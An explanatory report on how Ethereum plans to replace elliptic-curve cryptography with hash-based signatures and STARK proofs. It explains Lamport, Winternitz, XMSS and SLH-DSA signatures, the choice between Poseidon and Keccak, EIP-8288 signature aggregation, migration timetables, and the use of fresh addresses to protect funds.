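The public record may also grow more slowly from now on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused their AI research on cryptography after a request from the Trump administration. Academics and companies elsewhere can continue with the models they have. But if the pause lasts, a year without new lattice attacks will be much weaker evidence that lattice cryptography is secure than if the strongest models had been searching for them.

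## How hash-based signatures work and why Buterin prefers them

Buterin recommends hash-based signatures over lattice-based ones. They need only a hash function. The basic idea is nearly fifty years old and involves no algebra.

### One signature per key

Suppose Alice will answer a single yes-or-no question in public and wants everyone to be sure the answer is hers. Beforehand, she picks two secret random numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes the hash of each. To answer "yes", she reveals the "yes" number. Anyone can hash that number and compare the result with the hash she published, and nobody else could have produced the number without reversing the hash function.

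In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned this into a signature scheme. A message's hash, or digest, is 256 bits long. For each bit, Alice prepares two secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and she publishes the hashes of all 512 secrets as her public key. To sign, she reveals the 256 secrets that match the digest. At 32 bytes each, they total 8,192 bytes, 128 times the length of an ECDSA signature. The public key takes another 16,384 bytes.

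Alice must never sign a second message with the same key. Suppose digests had only four bits, and she signed 0110 and later 0011. She would have revealed both secrets for each of the second and fourth bits, so a thief could combine the published secrets to sign 0010 or 0111.

With a full 256-bit digest, two signatures expose both secrets for about half of the bits. The thief then needs a message whose digest matches on the other 128 bits, which takes about 2^128 tries to find. A third signature reduces that to about 2^64 tries and a fourth to about 2^32, which a laptop can do in minutes.

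### Hash chains

Robert Winternitz suggested a way to sign several bits with one secret, which requires more hashing. Alice hashes a secret number, then hashes the result, and so on until she has hashed 15 times. She publishes only the final value. With this chain she can sign one hexadecimal digit, a number from 0 to 15 that represents four bits. To sign a 5, she reveals the value she had after five hashes. A verifier hashes it ten more times and checks that the result matches the value she published.

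A thief can also run a chain forwards, so he can compute the value for 6 from the value for 5 and raise that digit. Alice therefore also signs a checksum, which is the total amount by which the digits fall short of 15. Raising any digit lowers the checksum, and the thief would have to run one of the checksum's chains backwards to sign the lower value.

A 256-bit digest has 64 hexadecimal digits, and the checksum, which is at most 960, needs three more. The signature therefore uses 67 chains and takes up 2,144 bytes, about a quarter of the size of Lamport's. Longer chains make the signature smaller. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, gives the example of a 256-step chain. Chains of about that length cover eight bits each, so 34 are enough and the signature shrinks to 1,088 bytes. But checking it takes more than 4,000 hashes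 on average, compared with about 500 for the 67 shorter chains.

Reusing a Winternitz key is more dangerous than reusing a Lamport key, because each signature also lets anyone compute every later value in its hash chains. Two signatures can be enough for a well-equipped thief to forge another.

### Many keys under one

Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of public-key cryptography, worked out how to represent many one-time keys with a single short public key. Alice might generate eight one-time keys and hash each one. She then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get one. That final value, the root of the tree, is her 32-byte public key.

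To sign with her third key, Alice sends the one-time signature and three hashes from the tree:

- the hash of key 4
- the hash that covers keys 1 and 2
- the hash that covers keys 5 to 8

The verifier runs the chains in the signature to their ends, which gives him key 3. He hashes it, combines the result with the three hashes Alice sent and checks that he arrives at the root.

Doubling the number of keys adds only one more hash to each signature. With a tree of about a million keys, each signature needs 20 of these hashes, or 640 bytes, so a signature with 67 chains comes to roughly 2,800 bytes. Creating the wallet is slower, because Alice has to compute about a billion hashes to find the root. XMSS, the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme, works this way, and Ethereum's leanXMSS is a version of it.

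### Keeping count

Software that signs with XMSS must record which one-time keys it has used. Cryptographers call such a scheme stateful, and the record is hard to keep reliably on a personal device. If Alice backs up her wallet on Monday, makes ten payments and restores the backup on Friday, the record reverts to Monday's version and her next payment reuses a key. Two phones set up from the same seed phrase can also sign with the same key.

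*The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that, according to the XMSS specification, the scheme's security guarantees fail if a signer reuses a state. Approved versions therefore restrict how users may generate and export keys. The US government permits stateful schemes but covers them in a separate recommendation (Federal Register, 2024).

A validator votes once per epoch (32 slots of 12 seconds each), so the epoch number can serve as the counter that determines which one-time key to use. This makes XMSS a much better fit for validators than for ordinary wallets. However, running one validator key on two machines, which can already lead to a fine, would also risk letting someone forge a signature.

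Keeping a counter can make signatures much shorter. Bitcoin developers have proposed a stateful scheme called SHRINCS, whose signatures can be as short as 324 bytes, according to a contributor named Alex in the discussion that Karetnikov started.

### Signatures without a counter

SPHINCS+ needs no counter because it has so many keys that a wallet can pick one at random for each message. The US standards agency NIST issued it as SLH-DSA in its *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). DI Management's *SLH-DSA Introduction* describes it as a few-time signature combined with a tree of trees.

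SLH-DSA-128s, the most compact approved version, has 2^63 keys. No computer could build a Merkle tree that large, so the scheme stacks seven layers of small trees, each tree holding 512 keys. Every key in an upper tree signs the root of one tree below it. The wallet can regenerate any small tree from a short seed, so it builds only the seven on the path from the chosen key to the top root. A key in these trees always signs the same root, so reusing it only repeats an identical signature, which does no harm.

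The keys at the bottom sign actual messages, and two messages may occasionally use the same key. SLH-DSA therefore uses few-time keys at this level. Each key consists of 14 sets of 4,096 secrets, and the message's digest determines which secret the wallet reveals from each set. If two messages share a key, a forger would need another message whose digest selects an already revealed secret in all 14 sets. Any one message has at most about a 1 in 2^154 chance of doing so. NIST had asked for schemes that would stay secure through 2^64 signatures per key, far more than any wallet will make.

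Avoiding the counter makes the signature much longer. In SLH-DSA-128s, each hash is 16 bytes long, and a signature contains:

- the 14 revealed secrets and their tree paths, 2,912 bytes
- seven Winternitz signatures, 3,920 bytes
- the paths through the seven layers, 1,008 bytes
- a random value, 16 bytes

The full signature is 7,856 bytes long and takes about two million hashes to produce. A faster version, SLH-DSA-128f, uses 22 layers of trees with eight keys per tree. It needs about a twentieth of the hashing, but its signature is more than twice as long.

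Quarkslab, a security company, lists the sizes of all six approved versions. The table compares them with ECDSA and the ML-DSA standard. Breaking a scheme in NIST's category 1 takes at least as much work as guessing a 128-bit key of a good cipher.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Both together | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on secp256k1 | 33 | 64 | 97 | None; a quantum computer breaks it |
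| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 | 2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 5,261 | 3 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7,219 | 5 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 7,888 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 17,120 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 16,224 | 16,272 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-192f | 48 | 35,664 | 35,712 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 29,856 | 5 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | 49,920 | 5 |

The smallest SLH-DSA signature is more than three times as long as the smallest ML-DSA signature. If a transaction must also carry the public key, the ratio falls to about two to one, because hash-based public keys are tiny. At security category 5, the ratio with the public key included is about four to one.

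Wallets don't need 2^64 signatures per key, so they could use versions with a lower limit and smaller signatures. The NIST draft *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six versions that allow only 2^24 signatures per key. Someone making a payment every minute would take almost 32 years to reach that limit. However, the draft is meant for uses such as signing software and certificates, and it doesn't approve these versions for general use. *SPHINCS minus*, another post on Ethereum's research forum, introduces variants for Ethereum. Some of them replace the standard's hash components with Keccak and lower the signature limit to what a blockchain wallet needs.

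### The case for relying only on a hash

Ethereum's researchers were leaning towards hashes before Buterin raised a further reason to use them, the risk that AI poses to lattices. Drake (2025) proposed in *lean Ethereum* that hash functions should secure the network's consensus, data and execution. His reasons were the quantum threat and the rise of compact proofs, which a network can also build from hashes.

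The cautious argument for hashes is that everyone already depends on them. An ECDSA wallet fails if someone solves the discrete logarithm problem, but it can also fail if someone breaks the hash function that condenses each transaction before signing. ML-DSA hashes its messages too. A hash-based wallet removes the discrete logarithm risk but keeps the hash risk. The Bitcoin developer conduition, replying to Karetnikov, wrote that such signatures rest on "strictly weaker assumptions than what we already depend on" and that no other family can claim this.

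In 1990 John Rompel proved that secure signatures are possible if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If AI could reverse every such function, no signature scheme would be secure. But the theorem doesn't show that Keccak or any other particular function is one-way.

The argument for hash-based signatures that bears most directly on AI is that hash functions lack mathematical structure. The signature schemes Ethereum uses now rely on structures such as Abelian groups, according to the *quantum resistance* page on its website. The elements of an Abelian group, such as points on an elliptic curve, can be combined in any order with the same result. Mathematicians have been proving theorems about groups for two centuries, and one theorem may apply to many curves at once. Someone attacking a conventional hash function has little such theory to use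 and mostly has to trace how small differences in the input spread through the function's rounds.

Quantum computers offer a general speedup in attacking hashes, but longer outputs can cancel it. Even with Grover's algorithm, reversing a 256-bit hash would take about 2^128 steps. Another quantum method finds collisions (two inputs with the same n-bit hash) in about 2^(n/3) steps instead of the usual 2^(n/2), though Ivezic notes that it assumes a great deal of quantum memory. Longer outputs also make signatures larger. Going from SLH-DSA-128s to SLH-DSA-256s doubles the length of each hash and makes the signature almost four times as long, because it contains more hashes as well as longer ones.

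A designer can also replace a weakened hash function without redesigning the scheme. Alex's example was replacing SHA-256, Bitcoin's hash function, with SHA-3. This helps developers more than coin holders, because an existing public key is the output of the old hash function. Its owner would still have to switch to a new key, ideally before anyone could exploit the weakness.

### How well the argument holds up

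Nobody has proved that any practical hash function is secure, and some famous ones have failed. MD5 came out in the early 1990s, and researchers found collisions in it in 2004. SHA-1 dates from 1995, and a team from Google and a Dutch research institute published a collision in 2017.

Those failures are less alarming for hash-based signatures than they sound. An attacker looking for a collision can choose both inputs, which gives him far more freedom than trying to reverse a given output. Nobody has published a practical way to reverse MD5 or SHA-1. According to NIST, SLH-DSA relies on hash functions being hard to reverse and on several related properties. Its designers avoided relying on collision resistance. A hash-based signature built on SHA-1 would probably still be hard to forge.

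Compact proofs lack this extra protection. They use Merkle trees to commit the prover to a large amount of data, and a prover who could find collisions could change the data afterwards. Ethereum needs such proofs to merge its validators' hash-based signatures, which can't be added together as BLS signatures can. A network that relies "only on hashes" may therefore rely on collision resistance, the property that failed first in both MD5 and SHA-1.

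According to a CryptoSlate report on the site cryptonewz, STARK-based proof systems often reached their advertised security only by assuming unproved mathematical conjectures in addition to a secure hash. Mathematicians refuted the most optimistic of these conjectures in late 2025. Designers can instead rely on weaker statements that have been proved, but the systems then produce longer proofs. This reliance on conjectures is a drawback for anyone who prefers hashes because they involve little mathematics.

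The venture capital firm a16z crypto made a related objection in October while arguing for lattices. According to EconoTimes, it accepted that hash-based cryptography is conservative but thought that merging signatures through proofs about other proofs would add complexity and security risks. Eli Ben-Sasson replied that the structure of lattices could make them attractive targets for AI. He co-founded StarkWare, which builds hash-based proof systems, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

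The disagreement is partly about which kind of failure is more likely. In the May discussion, conduition favoured hash-based signatures, arguing that most vulnerabilities come from faulty implementations and that an experienced engineer could implement SLH-DSA in a weekend. That argument works well for a wallet, but for a network that has to prove thousands of signatures at once, the risk of faulty implementations supports a16z crypto's position. Buterin's preference makes most sense if errors in code are easier to find and repair than a failure of the underlying mathematics. AI is already finding many software flaws, which makes them easier to repair but also easier to exploit.

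There is little direct evidence on whether hashes are harder than lattices for AI to attack. Ivezic reports that Anthropic also used the model that weakened HAWK to attack several functions with no lattice structure, including SHA-1. It improved those attacks by less than a factor of ten, compared with about 67 million for the small version of HAWK. This fits Buterin's view, but HAWK was also much newer than SHA-1, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from structure and how much from SHA-1's longer public scrutiny.

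### Hashes designed for proofs

The strongest objection to a hash-only Ethereum used to be its reliance on Poseidon, an unusual hash function. Proof systems typically represent a computation as equations between numbers modulo a large prime. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, so expressing it in that form can take tens of thousands of equations. Poseidon, which Lorenzo Grassi, Dmitry Khovratovich and three colleagues published in 2019, operates directly on the numbers the proof system uses, so it often needs only hundreds.

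The same feature could also help an attacker. Poseidon mixes its numbers over many rounds by multiplying them by constants, adding them and raising them to a small power. Someone trying to reverse it faces a system of polynomial equations, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. If each round cubes its inputs, the degree of the equations can reach 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, after 20 rounds. Poseidon is secure only if that growth makes the system too hard to solve and nobody finds a way around it.

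The difference from conventional hashes is one of degree. Ivezic points out that Keccak is also highly structured, and each of its 24 rounds can be written as quadratic equations in single bits. But Keccak has had much more scrutiny. Cryptanalysts studied it throughout the public competition it won in 2012, and by 2020 they had found collisions only in weakened versions with up to six rounds.

The Ethereum Foundation tried to get comparable scrutiny for Poseidon within a few years. In November 2024 it started a programme under Khovratovich, George Kadianakis and Antonio Sanso, with research grants, workshops and rewards for attacks. The maximum rewards announced totalled about $1.36 million, including $992,000 for collisions in the original version, Poseidon1.

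The public results were mixed:

- Nobody published a practical break of a recommended version with all its rounds.
- Researchers solved challenges on deliberately weakened versions and, in April 2026, claimed $32,000 for a partial collision in the full Poseidon1.
- Grassi and two colleagues confirmed the overall security of both Poseidon1 and its faster successor, Poseidon2, against the algebraic attacks they analysed.
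- In February 2026 Buterin wrote that the programme had found problems in Poseidon2 that would require extra rounds or a return to Poseidon1.

The less dramatic problem was that the estimates remained uncertain. The Foundation's grant page described existing figures for one class of attack as very imprecise. Without a reliable estimate, a designer can't tell whether extra rounds provide a generous or inadequate margin. The test of AI was mildly reassuring, since Anthropic's model improved the attack on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, much as it did with SHA-1. This is evidence against a simple rule that AI makes faster progress on more algebraic designs.

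Buterin's doubts had already led him to resist building Poseidon into Ethereum as a ready-made function, as Solana, Starknet and Stellar have done with their networks. In February he explained that if the Foundation later changed the design, every new version of Ethereum's software would still have to support a function that nobody used.

In August 2026 Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's base layer. He called it the end of an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole. The Foundation made the decision because new proof systems that calculate with bits could prove conventional hashes efficiently enough, not because of a break in Poseidon. A prototype called Flock proved 42,100 SHA-256 operations or 30,700 Keccak operations a second on a single laptop processor core.

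Drake was then considering the SHA and BLAKE families. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that on 24 November, Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 over Poseidon, SHA2-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. They said they wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide security margin. Ethereum already uses Keccak for addresses, so its software would not need to add another general-purpose hash.

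Choosing Keccak over BLAKE3 sacrifices some speed. Danga gives about 2.2 million operations a second for BLAKE3 on a 16-processor machine, and more than 500,000 for Keccak on the researchers' target hardware. The researchers rejected BLAKE3 because it has only seven rounds and cryptanalysts have studied it little. Buterin once estimated that a post-quantum Ethereum would need 200,000 hashes a second, and Ivezic puts the present workload at about 374,000 before overheads. Keccak seems fast enough for either workload, though Ivezic's figure leaves little room to spare.

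If client developers adopt the recommendation, it largely answers the objection for Ethereum's own future signatures. Rollups and other services that already use Poseidon don't have to change, so money in them may still depend on Poseidon.

### What hashes cannot replace

Hashes can't provide FHE or the other kinds of encryption that lattices and curves do. The closest substitute is a set of puzzles that Merkle devised in the 1970s, which let two strangers agree on a secret key using little more than a hash function. If they each do n steps of work, an eavesdropper needs about n² steps to find the key. If they each do a billion steps, the eavesdropper needs only about 2^60, which is within reach of a large cluster. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no method that treats the hash as a black box can do better.

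This hardly matters to someone who only signs payments, since a signature doesn't conceal anything. It matters more for stealth addresses, which let Bob create a new address for Alice that nobody else can link to her. Bob and Alice need a shared secret for that, and today they get it from elliptic curves. A quantum-resistant replacement would most likely use lattices. Even a purely hash-based wallet, if opened through a website, depends on elliptic curves, ML-KEM or both to protect the connection.

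## What a hash-only Ethereum requires

Each of the four curve-based parts of Ethereum uses algebra to do something a hash function can't do directly, such as adding thousands of signatures together. To replace the curves, developers plan to combine hash-based signatures with STARKs, which are compact proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly. STARKs are also built from hash functions.

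Changes to the network start as numbered public documents called Ethereum Improvement Proposals, or EIPs. A proposal takes effect only if the teams that write Ethereum's software include it in a scheduled upgrade, known as a fork, and operators install the upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation can recommend a plan but can't impose one.

### The four replacements

| Part | Now | Planned replacement | State in early December 2026 |
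|---|---|---|---|
| Validators' votes | BLS signatures | leanXMSS signatures, merged by a proof | Running on test networks; merging role in draft |
| Ordinary accounts | ECDSA | leanSPHINCS signatures, through EIP-8141 and EIP-8288 | Draft rules; EIP-8288 has no reference software |
| Rollup data | KZG commitments | Hash-based commitments | Proposed in outline |
| Applications' zero-knowledge proofs | Mostly curve-based | STARKs | Already in use, but expensive to check |

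Work on the validators is furthest along. In an early 2026 talk, *Post-quantum security & Ethereum's 2026 roadmap*, Tomasz Stańczak, then one of the Ethereum Foundation's leaders, said that several software teams were already running a shared test network with post-quantum signatures.

The hard part is the volume of signature data. If 640,000 validators each vote once every 32 slots, about 20,000 votes arrive in each twelve-second slot. At roughly 2,800 bytes per hash-based signature, that is 56 megabytes per slot. BLS avoids this problem because it can merge the signatures on identical votes into a single 96-byte signature. *Exploring lean Ethereum* explains that a hash-only network would send a proof that many valid signatures exist instead of the individual signatures.

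Somebody has to generate that proof within seconds. *EIP-8292* (Shukla, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which Drake co-authored, proposes a separate role for this, the aggregator. Operators of powerful computers would volunteer for the role, so ordinary block producers would not need such hardware. The draft warns that the work could become concentrated among operators with stronger machines, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures*. An aggregator could not invent a vote, because the proof covers only valid signatures, but a few aggregators acting together could leave votes out or delay them.

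KZG is harder to replace than it looks because it does two jobs. Before a rollup's data is published, software adds redundant pieces so that anyone can rebuild the whole from a fraction of the pieces. KZG lets a computer confirm both that a sampled piece belongs to the data and that the redundant pieces are correct. A Merkle tree can confirm only that a piece belongs to the data. Someone could build one over meaningless redundant pieces, so the replacement also needs a proof that those pieces are correct. The forum post *Recursive-STARK-based bandwidth-efficient mempool* suggests using one merging technique for this data, for validators' votes and for users' signatures.

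The Foundation can't replace the zero-knowledge proofs in applications. Each rollup or privacy service has to change its own program, and some, like Tornado Cash's pools, have programs that nobody can change.

Ethereum's rules currently require ordinary accounts to use ECDSA. EIP-8141 would let an account use its own program to decide which payments to accept, which is called account abstraction. Each transaction would be split into steps called frames, one of which would run that program. The Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026) describes this as a natural way to move accounts off ECDSA. An account that accepts both old and new signatures is only as secure as the weaker kind, so the owner would also have to disable the old key.

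### Before and after the October warning

In July 2025 Drake had already proposed a replacement for each layer of the network: merged signatures for consensus, new commitments for data, and proofs of execution instead of having every computer rerun every transaction. The proofs are mainly meant to increase speed. Drake wanted Ethereum itself to handle 10,000 transactions a second, and checking one proof is much faster than rerunning the transactions.

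In January 2026 the Foundation made post-quantum security a top strategic priority, with a dedicated team and $2 million in research prizes, according to The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026). Buterin's plan of 26 February covered the four vulnerable parts, proposing hash-based signatures with STARK merging for validators and EIP-8141 for accounts. The choice of hash function was still open. Live Bitcoin News reports that he thought traditional hashes might be too slow and mentioned Poseidon2 and BLAKE3 as options.

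That week Drake presented the Strawmap, a provisional timetable of seven forks through 2029, one every six months. The draft rules for merging users' signatures and validators' votes followed in June. Over the summer, after a meeting of researchers in Berlin, Buterin revised the roadmap and described a three-to-four-year overhaul, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines 'Lean Ethereum' Roadmap, a Three-to-Four-Year Protocol Overhaul*. He also wanted to move much of the validator records off the chain and have validators prove their own status. His target was about six bytes of stored data per validator, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin proposes ‘Extremely Lean’ Ethereum*.

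Buterin made his argument about AI and lattices in October, after all of this, so AI is better understood as a reason to keep to the plan than as its origin.

After October, the main changes were to the timetable and the stated aim. At the Devcon conference in Mumbai on 3 November, Drake hoped for a full "post-quantum and post-AI" transition by December 2028. The Foundation's own target is December 2029 and covers only quantum resistance (EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope*). Ten days after Drake spoke, a group called Ethlabs proposed making consensus and accounts the main security priority for 2027. It argued that quantum defences address only part of the risk, because AI can speed up codebreaking and software weaknesses are a separate danger (EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority*).

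By 2 December, EconoTimes had reported that Drake described a combined upgrade called PQAI. It would replace ECDSA, BLS and KZG with Keccak-based signatures, hash-only proofs and hash-based data sampling. Each implementation would also be formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked proof would show the code meets its specification. These details come from a press report, not a specification, so they may be wrong.

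PQAI would reportedly arrive in the I* fork, or possibly in Hegota, the fork before it. The discussion page for *EIP-8292* puts the validators' change in L*. Fork names run in alphabetical order, so PQAI would bring that change forward by at least three forks, or eighteen months on the Strawmap's schedule.

### The cost of a signature

Ethereum measures computation in units called gas. Users pay for each unit, and each block has a gas limit. In February, Buterin estimated that checking a hash-based signature takes about 200,000 gas, compared with about 3,000 for an ECDSA signature.

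An ordinary transfer of ether has long used 21,000 gas. Switching to hash-based signatures would raise that to about 218,000, so a 60-million-gas block would hold about 275 transfers instead of nearly 2,900. Stańczak expected basic transactions to become 10 to 20 times more expensive, which is consistent with these figures.

Applications that use zero-knowledge proofs face higher gas fees. According to Buterin, checking a curve-based proof takes up to 500,000 gas, while checking a STARK takes close to 10 million.

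### How one proof replaces many signatures

Checking a hash-based signature means computing a known series of hashes. Suppose a block builder, the operator who assembles a block, has 1,000 signatures to check. The builder can do all the work once and prove it to everyone else:

1. The builder runs the 1,000 checks and records every intermediate value in a long table.
2. The builder adds redundancy to the table, in such a way that even one wrong step spreads errors over a large share of the positions.
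3. The builder puts the enlarged table into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, which fixes the contents.
4. A hash of that root determines which positions to inspect, so the builder can't choose convenient ones.
5. The builder publishes the values at those positions, and everyone else checks only those.

If a false table had errors at half its positions, 100 random inspections would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of missing all of them. Real systems use polynomials to create the redundancy and test the rules between steps. Some STARK systems rely on unproved conjectures that let designers use fewer inspections, which makes the proofs shorter.

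Verifying a STARK is also a computation, so a new STARK can show that several earlier ones are valid. *EIP-8288* (Buterin and Coratger, 2026), which builds on EIP-8141, proposes using this for ordinary payments.

Suppose Alice pays Carol under these rules. Her wallet signs with leanSPHINCS, which needs no counter. Her transaction contains a 96-byte entry that identifies the signature scheme, the message and her public key. The signature travels beside the transaction through the mempool. About once a second, computers in the mempool combine everything they have received into one proof and pass it on. The builder leaves Alice's signature out of the block and makes a final proof for exactly the payments in it. Alice's account program checks that the right entry is present, and the rest of the network checks the proof.

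Buterin and Coratger put hash-based signatures at 2 to 3 kilobytes each. They cap the proof at 1 mebibyte, which they say is about three times the size of measured proofs. The table uses 2.5 kilobytes per signature and an assumed proof size of 350 kilobytes at every scale.

| Payments in the block | All signatures in full | 96-byte entries plus one proof |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 kB | 360 kB |
| 1,000 | 2,500 kB | 446 kB |
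| 10,000 | 25,000 kB | 1,310 kB |

Merging signatures cuts the data by more than 80% at 1,000 payments but increases it at 100. Buterin and Coratger likewise estimate that sending the signatures in full may take less space for up to about a hundred signatures.

The proposed charge is 3,000 gas per signature plus 30,000 for a share of the block's proof. A thousand payments would then need 33 million gas for signatures instead of 150 to 200 million. If nothing else about a transfer changed, its total cost would be about 51,000 gas, nearly two and a half times today's. The authors chose these prices, and developers could still change them.

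The saving for zero-knowledge proofs would be far greater. An application could list a STARK as an entry for 60,000 gas instead of having Ethereum check it for about 10 million. But the draft only reserves a place for this feature, called leanSTARK, and any transaction that used it would be invalid.

Other parts are unsettled too. In late November, days after Foundation researchers had recommended Keccak, the draft still named BLAKE2s as the hash for the list of entries, with BLAKE3 the leading candidate to replace it. Buterin also endorsed a component called leanPCS on 16 November for merging proofs under EIP-8288, according to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses leanPCS for Ethereum Quantum Defense* (2026), an AI-generated news report. "PCS" usually stands for polynomial commitment scheme, the part of a proof system that fixes the table and opens selected positions. The draft doesn't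 mention leanPCS, as EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* pointed out the next day. The omission can be consistent with Buterin's endorsement, since the draft leaves most of the proof system to separate software, but leanPCS has no settled place in the rules.

Merging also creates a single point of failure. If a flaw let someone produce a false proof, that person could authorise payments from any account that relied on the system without breaking any signatures. Buterin and Coratger acknowledge that proofs about proofs make the whole scheme harder to verify formally. They note that many live systems already depend on such proofs, which is reassuring about the general method but less so about new code. Stańczak said that AI had made formal verification much faster, so AI may also help developers check the replacement for curves.

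### Leaving room for lattices

The hash-based signatures planned for Ethereum take 2 to 3 kilobytes, about the same as the lattice standard ML-DSA, and Buterin and Coratger estimate a similar cost for lattice signatures on Ethereum. The US standard for hash-based signatures produces much larger ones, but Ethereum doesn't plan to use it. Among lattice schemes, only Falcon has signatures clearly smaller than those planned for Ethereum, at 666 bytes in its smallest version.

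Stańczak liked Falcon's predictable worst-case running time, because Ethereum has to price every operation on the assumption that an attacker will trigger its slowest case. He also thought Falcon was hard to implement safely. A carelessly written program can leak the private key through small differences in signing time.

Standardisation may be the better argument for lattices. ML-DSA is a US standard, so makers of secure hardware have a reason to support it. Regulated custodians may also have to use approved schemes, and leanSPHINCS isn't one. Lattices may eventually offer the threshold signatures and key derivation that hash functions can't easily provide.

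After a16z crypto criticized the hash-only plan, Buterin discussed these options on X with Eli Ben-Sasson of StarkWare and Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the cryptocurrency firm Delphi Labs. Shapiro defended the hash-based roadmap as the most practical choice, but suggested that accounts and wallets could eventually support lattice signatures if they proved secure against AI. Buterin agreed, arguing that users could sign with any scheme, turn the signature into a STARK on their own device and submit it through EIP-8288. Ben-Sasson, who had argued against lattices, also came to support that approach.

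EconoTimes published its account on 19 October without dating the posts. The posts can't be older than 3 June, when Buterin and Coratger created the draft. *Vitalik Buterin plantea EIP-8288 para abaratar criptografía de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026), published on 21 October, covers Buterin's defence of the same proposal. The exchange therefore most likely took place in mid-October, after Buterin predicted serious damage to lattices.

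His openness is consistent with that prediction. A failure of lattice signatures would endanger the whole network if validators used them, but only Alice's money if she chose them for her own account. A STARK might protect even her money if her wallet built the proof to reveal only a hash of her lattice public key, since an attacker would then have no key to work on. Not every STARK hides its inputs, though, and the wallet would need to generate a proof of more than 128 kilobytes.

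In February, Buterin suggested adding fast functions for lattice arithmetic to Ethereum. By October he preferred EIP-8288 because developers would not need to add a built-in function for every new signature scheme. But the route he recommended depends on leanSTARK, a feature that the draft reserves but does not yet enable. Until it is enabled, a user who wants lattice signatures would have to pay for Ethereum to check them in full.

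### The timetable

| Event or plan | Date |
|---|---|
| Drake's worst case for ECDSA, given in October 2026 | Within months |
| Ethlabs' proposed priority for consensus and accounts | 2027 |
| End of the two years Buterin gave for damage to lattices | October 2028 |
| Drake's hope for the full transition | December 2028 |
| Foundation's target for accounts, validators and data | December 2029 |
| Buterin's overhaul, counted from summer 2026 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
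| Stańczak's estimate for research and then integration | 2030 to 2032 |

None of the plans for a full replacement would be ready in time for Drake's worst case, since even the fastest leaves Ethereum on elliptic curves for two more years. Stańczak allowed two to three years for research and implementation and another two to three for the migration, unless people felt there was an emergency. His estimate is the most useful for judging the others because it includes the time wallets and exchanges need after the developers finish. According to Ethereum's post-quantum website, there are hundreds of millions of accounts to upgrade.

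The pace of forks matters as much as the cryptography. Seven forks at six-month intervals would take three and a half years. Stańczak thought nine-month intervals might be more realistic in 2026, and at that pace seven forks would take more than five years. The Strawmap also aims to shorten slots gradually from twelve seconds to two, which would leave less time to generate each proof.

Buterin saw a good chance of serious damage to lattice-based signatures within two years, which helps explain why he chose a hash-only design. A lattice-based Ethereum completed in December 2029 would have gone live fourteen months after that two-year period ended.

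Other networks have announced earlier dates for narrower goals. Solana aims to protect assets by March 2027, and Zcash's developers planned to introduce quantum-resistant signatures in December 2026 (Baird, 2026, *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*). Ethereum could also protect accounts before the rest of its protocol, but those accounts would still depend on validators that sign with BLS.

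### What an emergency would leave unprotected

If someone broke the wallet curve before the replacements were ready, developers could try to freeze vulnerable accounts. Stańczak described a way for owners to unlock their accounts by proving they know the seed phrase behind the key, without revealing the phrase. This could work because wallets hash the phrase to get the private key, so a thief who calculated the private key from the public one would still not know the phrase.

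Owners whose software generated a key directly, without a seed phrase, might never recover their money. They could include holders of very large sums, because some institutions create keys jointly on several machines. Owners who have lost their seed phrase but still have the key would also be locked out.

A freeze also requires a fork, which has to happen before the theft. If a new algorithm broke the signatures, the first public sign could be money leaving an account.

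Freezing accounts would not protect the validators' votes. In February Buterin suggested an intermediate stage with fewer signatures per slot, which would reduce the need to merge them. With 500 votes per slot, hash-based signatures would take about 1.4 megabytes, which the network might handle without proofs. But the chain would rely on far fewer voters at a time, and validators would first have to register new keys while their old ones still worked.

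Operators could go back to downloading all rollup data instead of checking samples, but the network would lose much of the capacity that sampling provides. Applications that rely on curve-based proofs would have to stop accepting them, which is possible only if someone can still change the applications' programs.

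## Fresh addresses, off-chain multisig confirmations and the risk of moving funds

Until Ethereum and Bitcoin replace their signature schemes, a holder's main defence against a broken curve is to keep the public key hidden by using a fresh address. Buterin recommended this in October to anyone who could easily arrange it, and told everyone else not to rush.

The practice long predates the worry about AI. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, points out that in 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto recommended a new key pair for every transaction for privacy, to keep payments from "being linked to a common owner". Wise mocks Drake for presenting an old habit as a discovery, which is fair, but many holders never adopted it.

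### A payment and its change

Suppose Alice has 4 ether at a fresh address, A, and wants to pay Dave 1 ether. Her wallet creates another fresh address, B. It then signs two transactions, one sending 1 ether to Dave and one sending the rest to B, and broadcasts them together.

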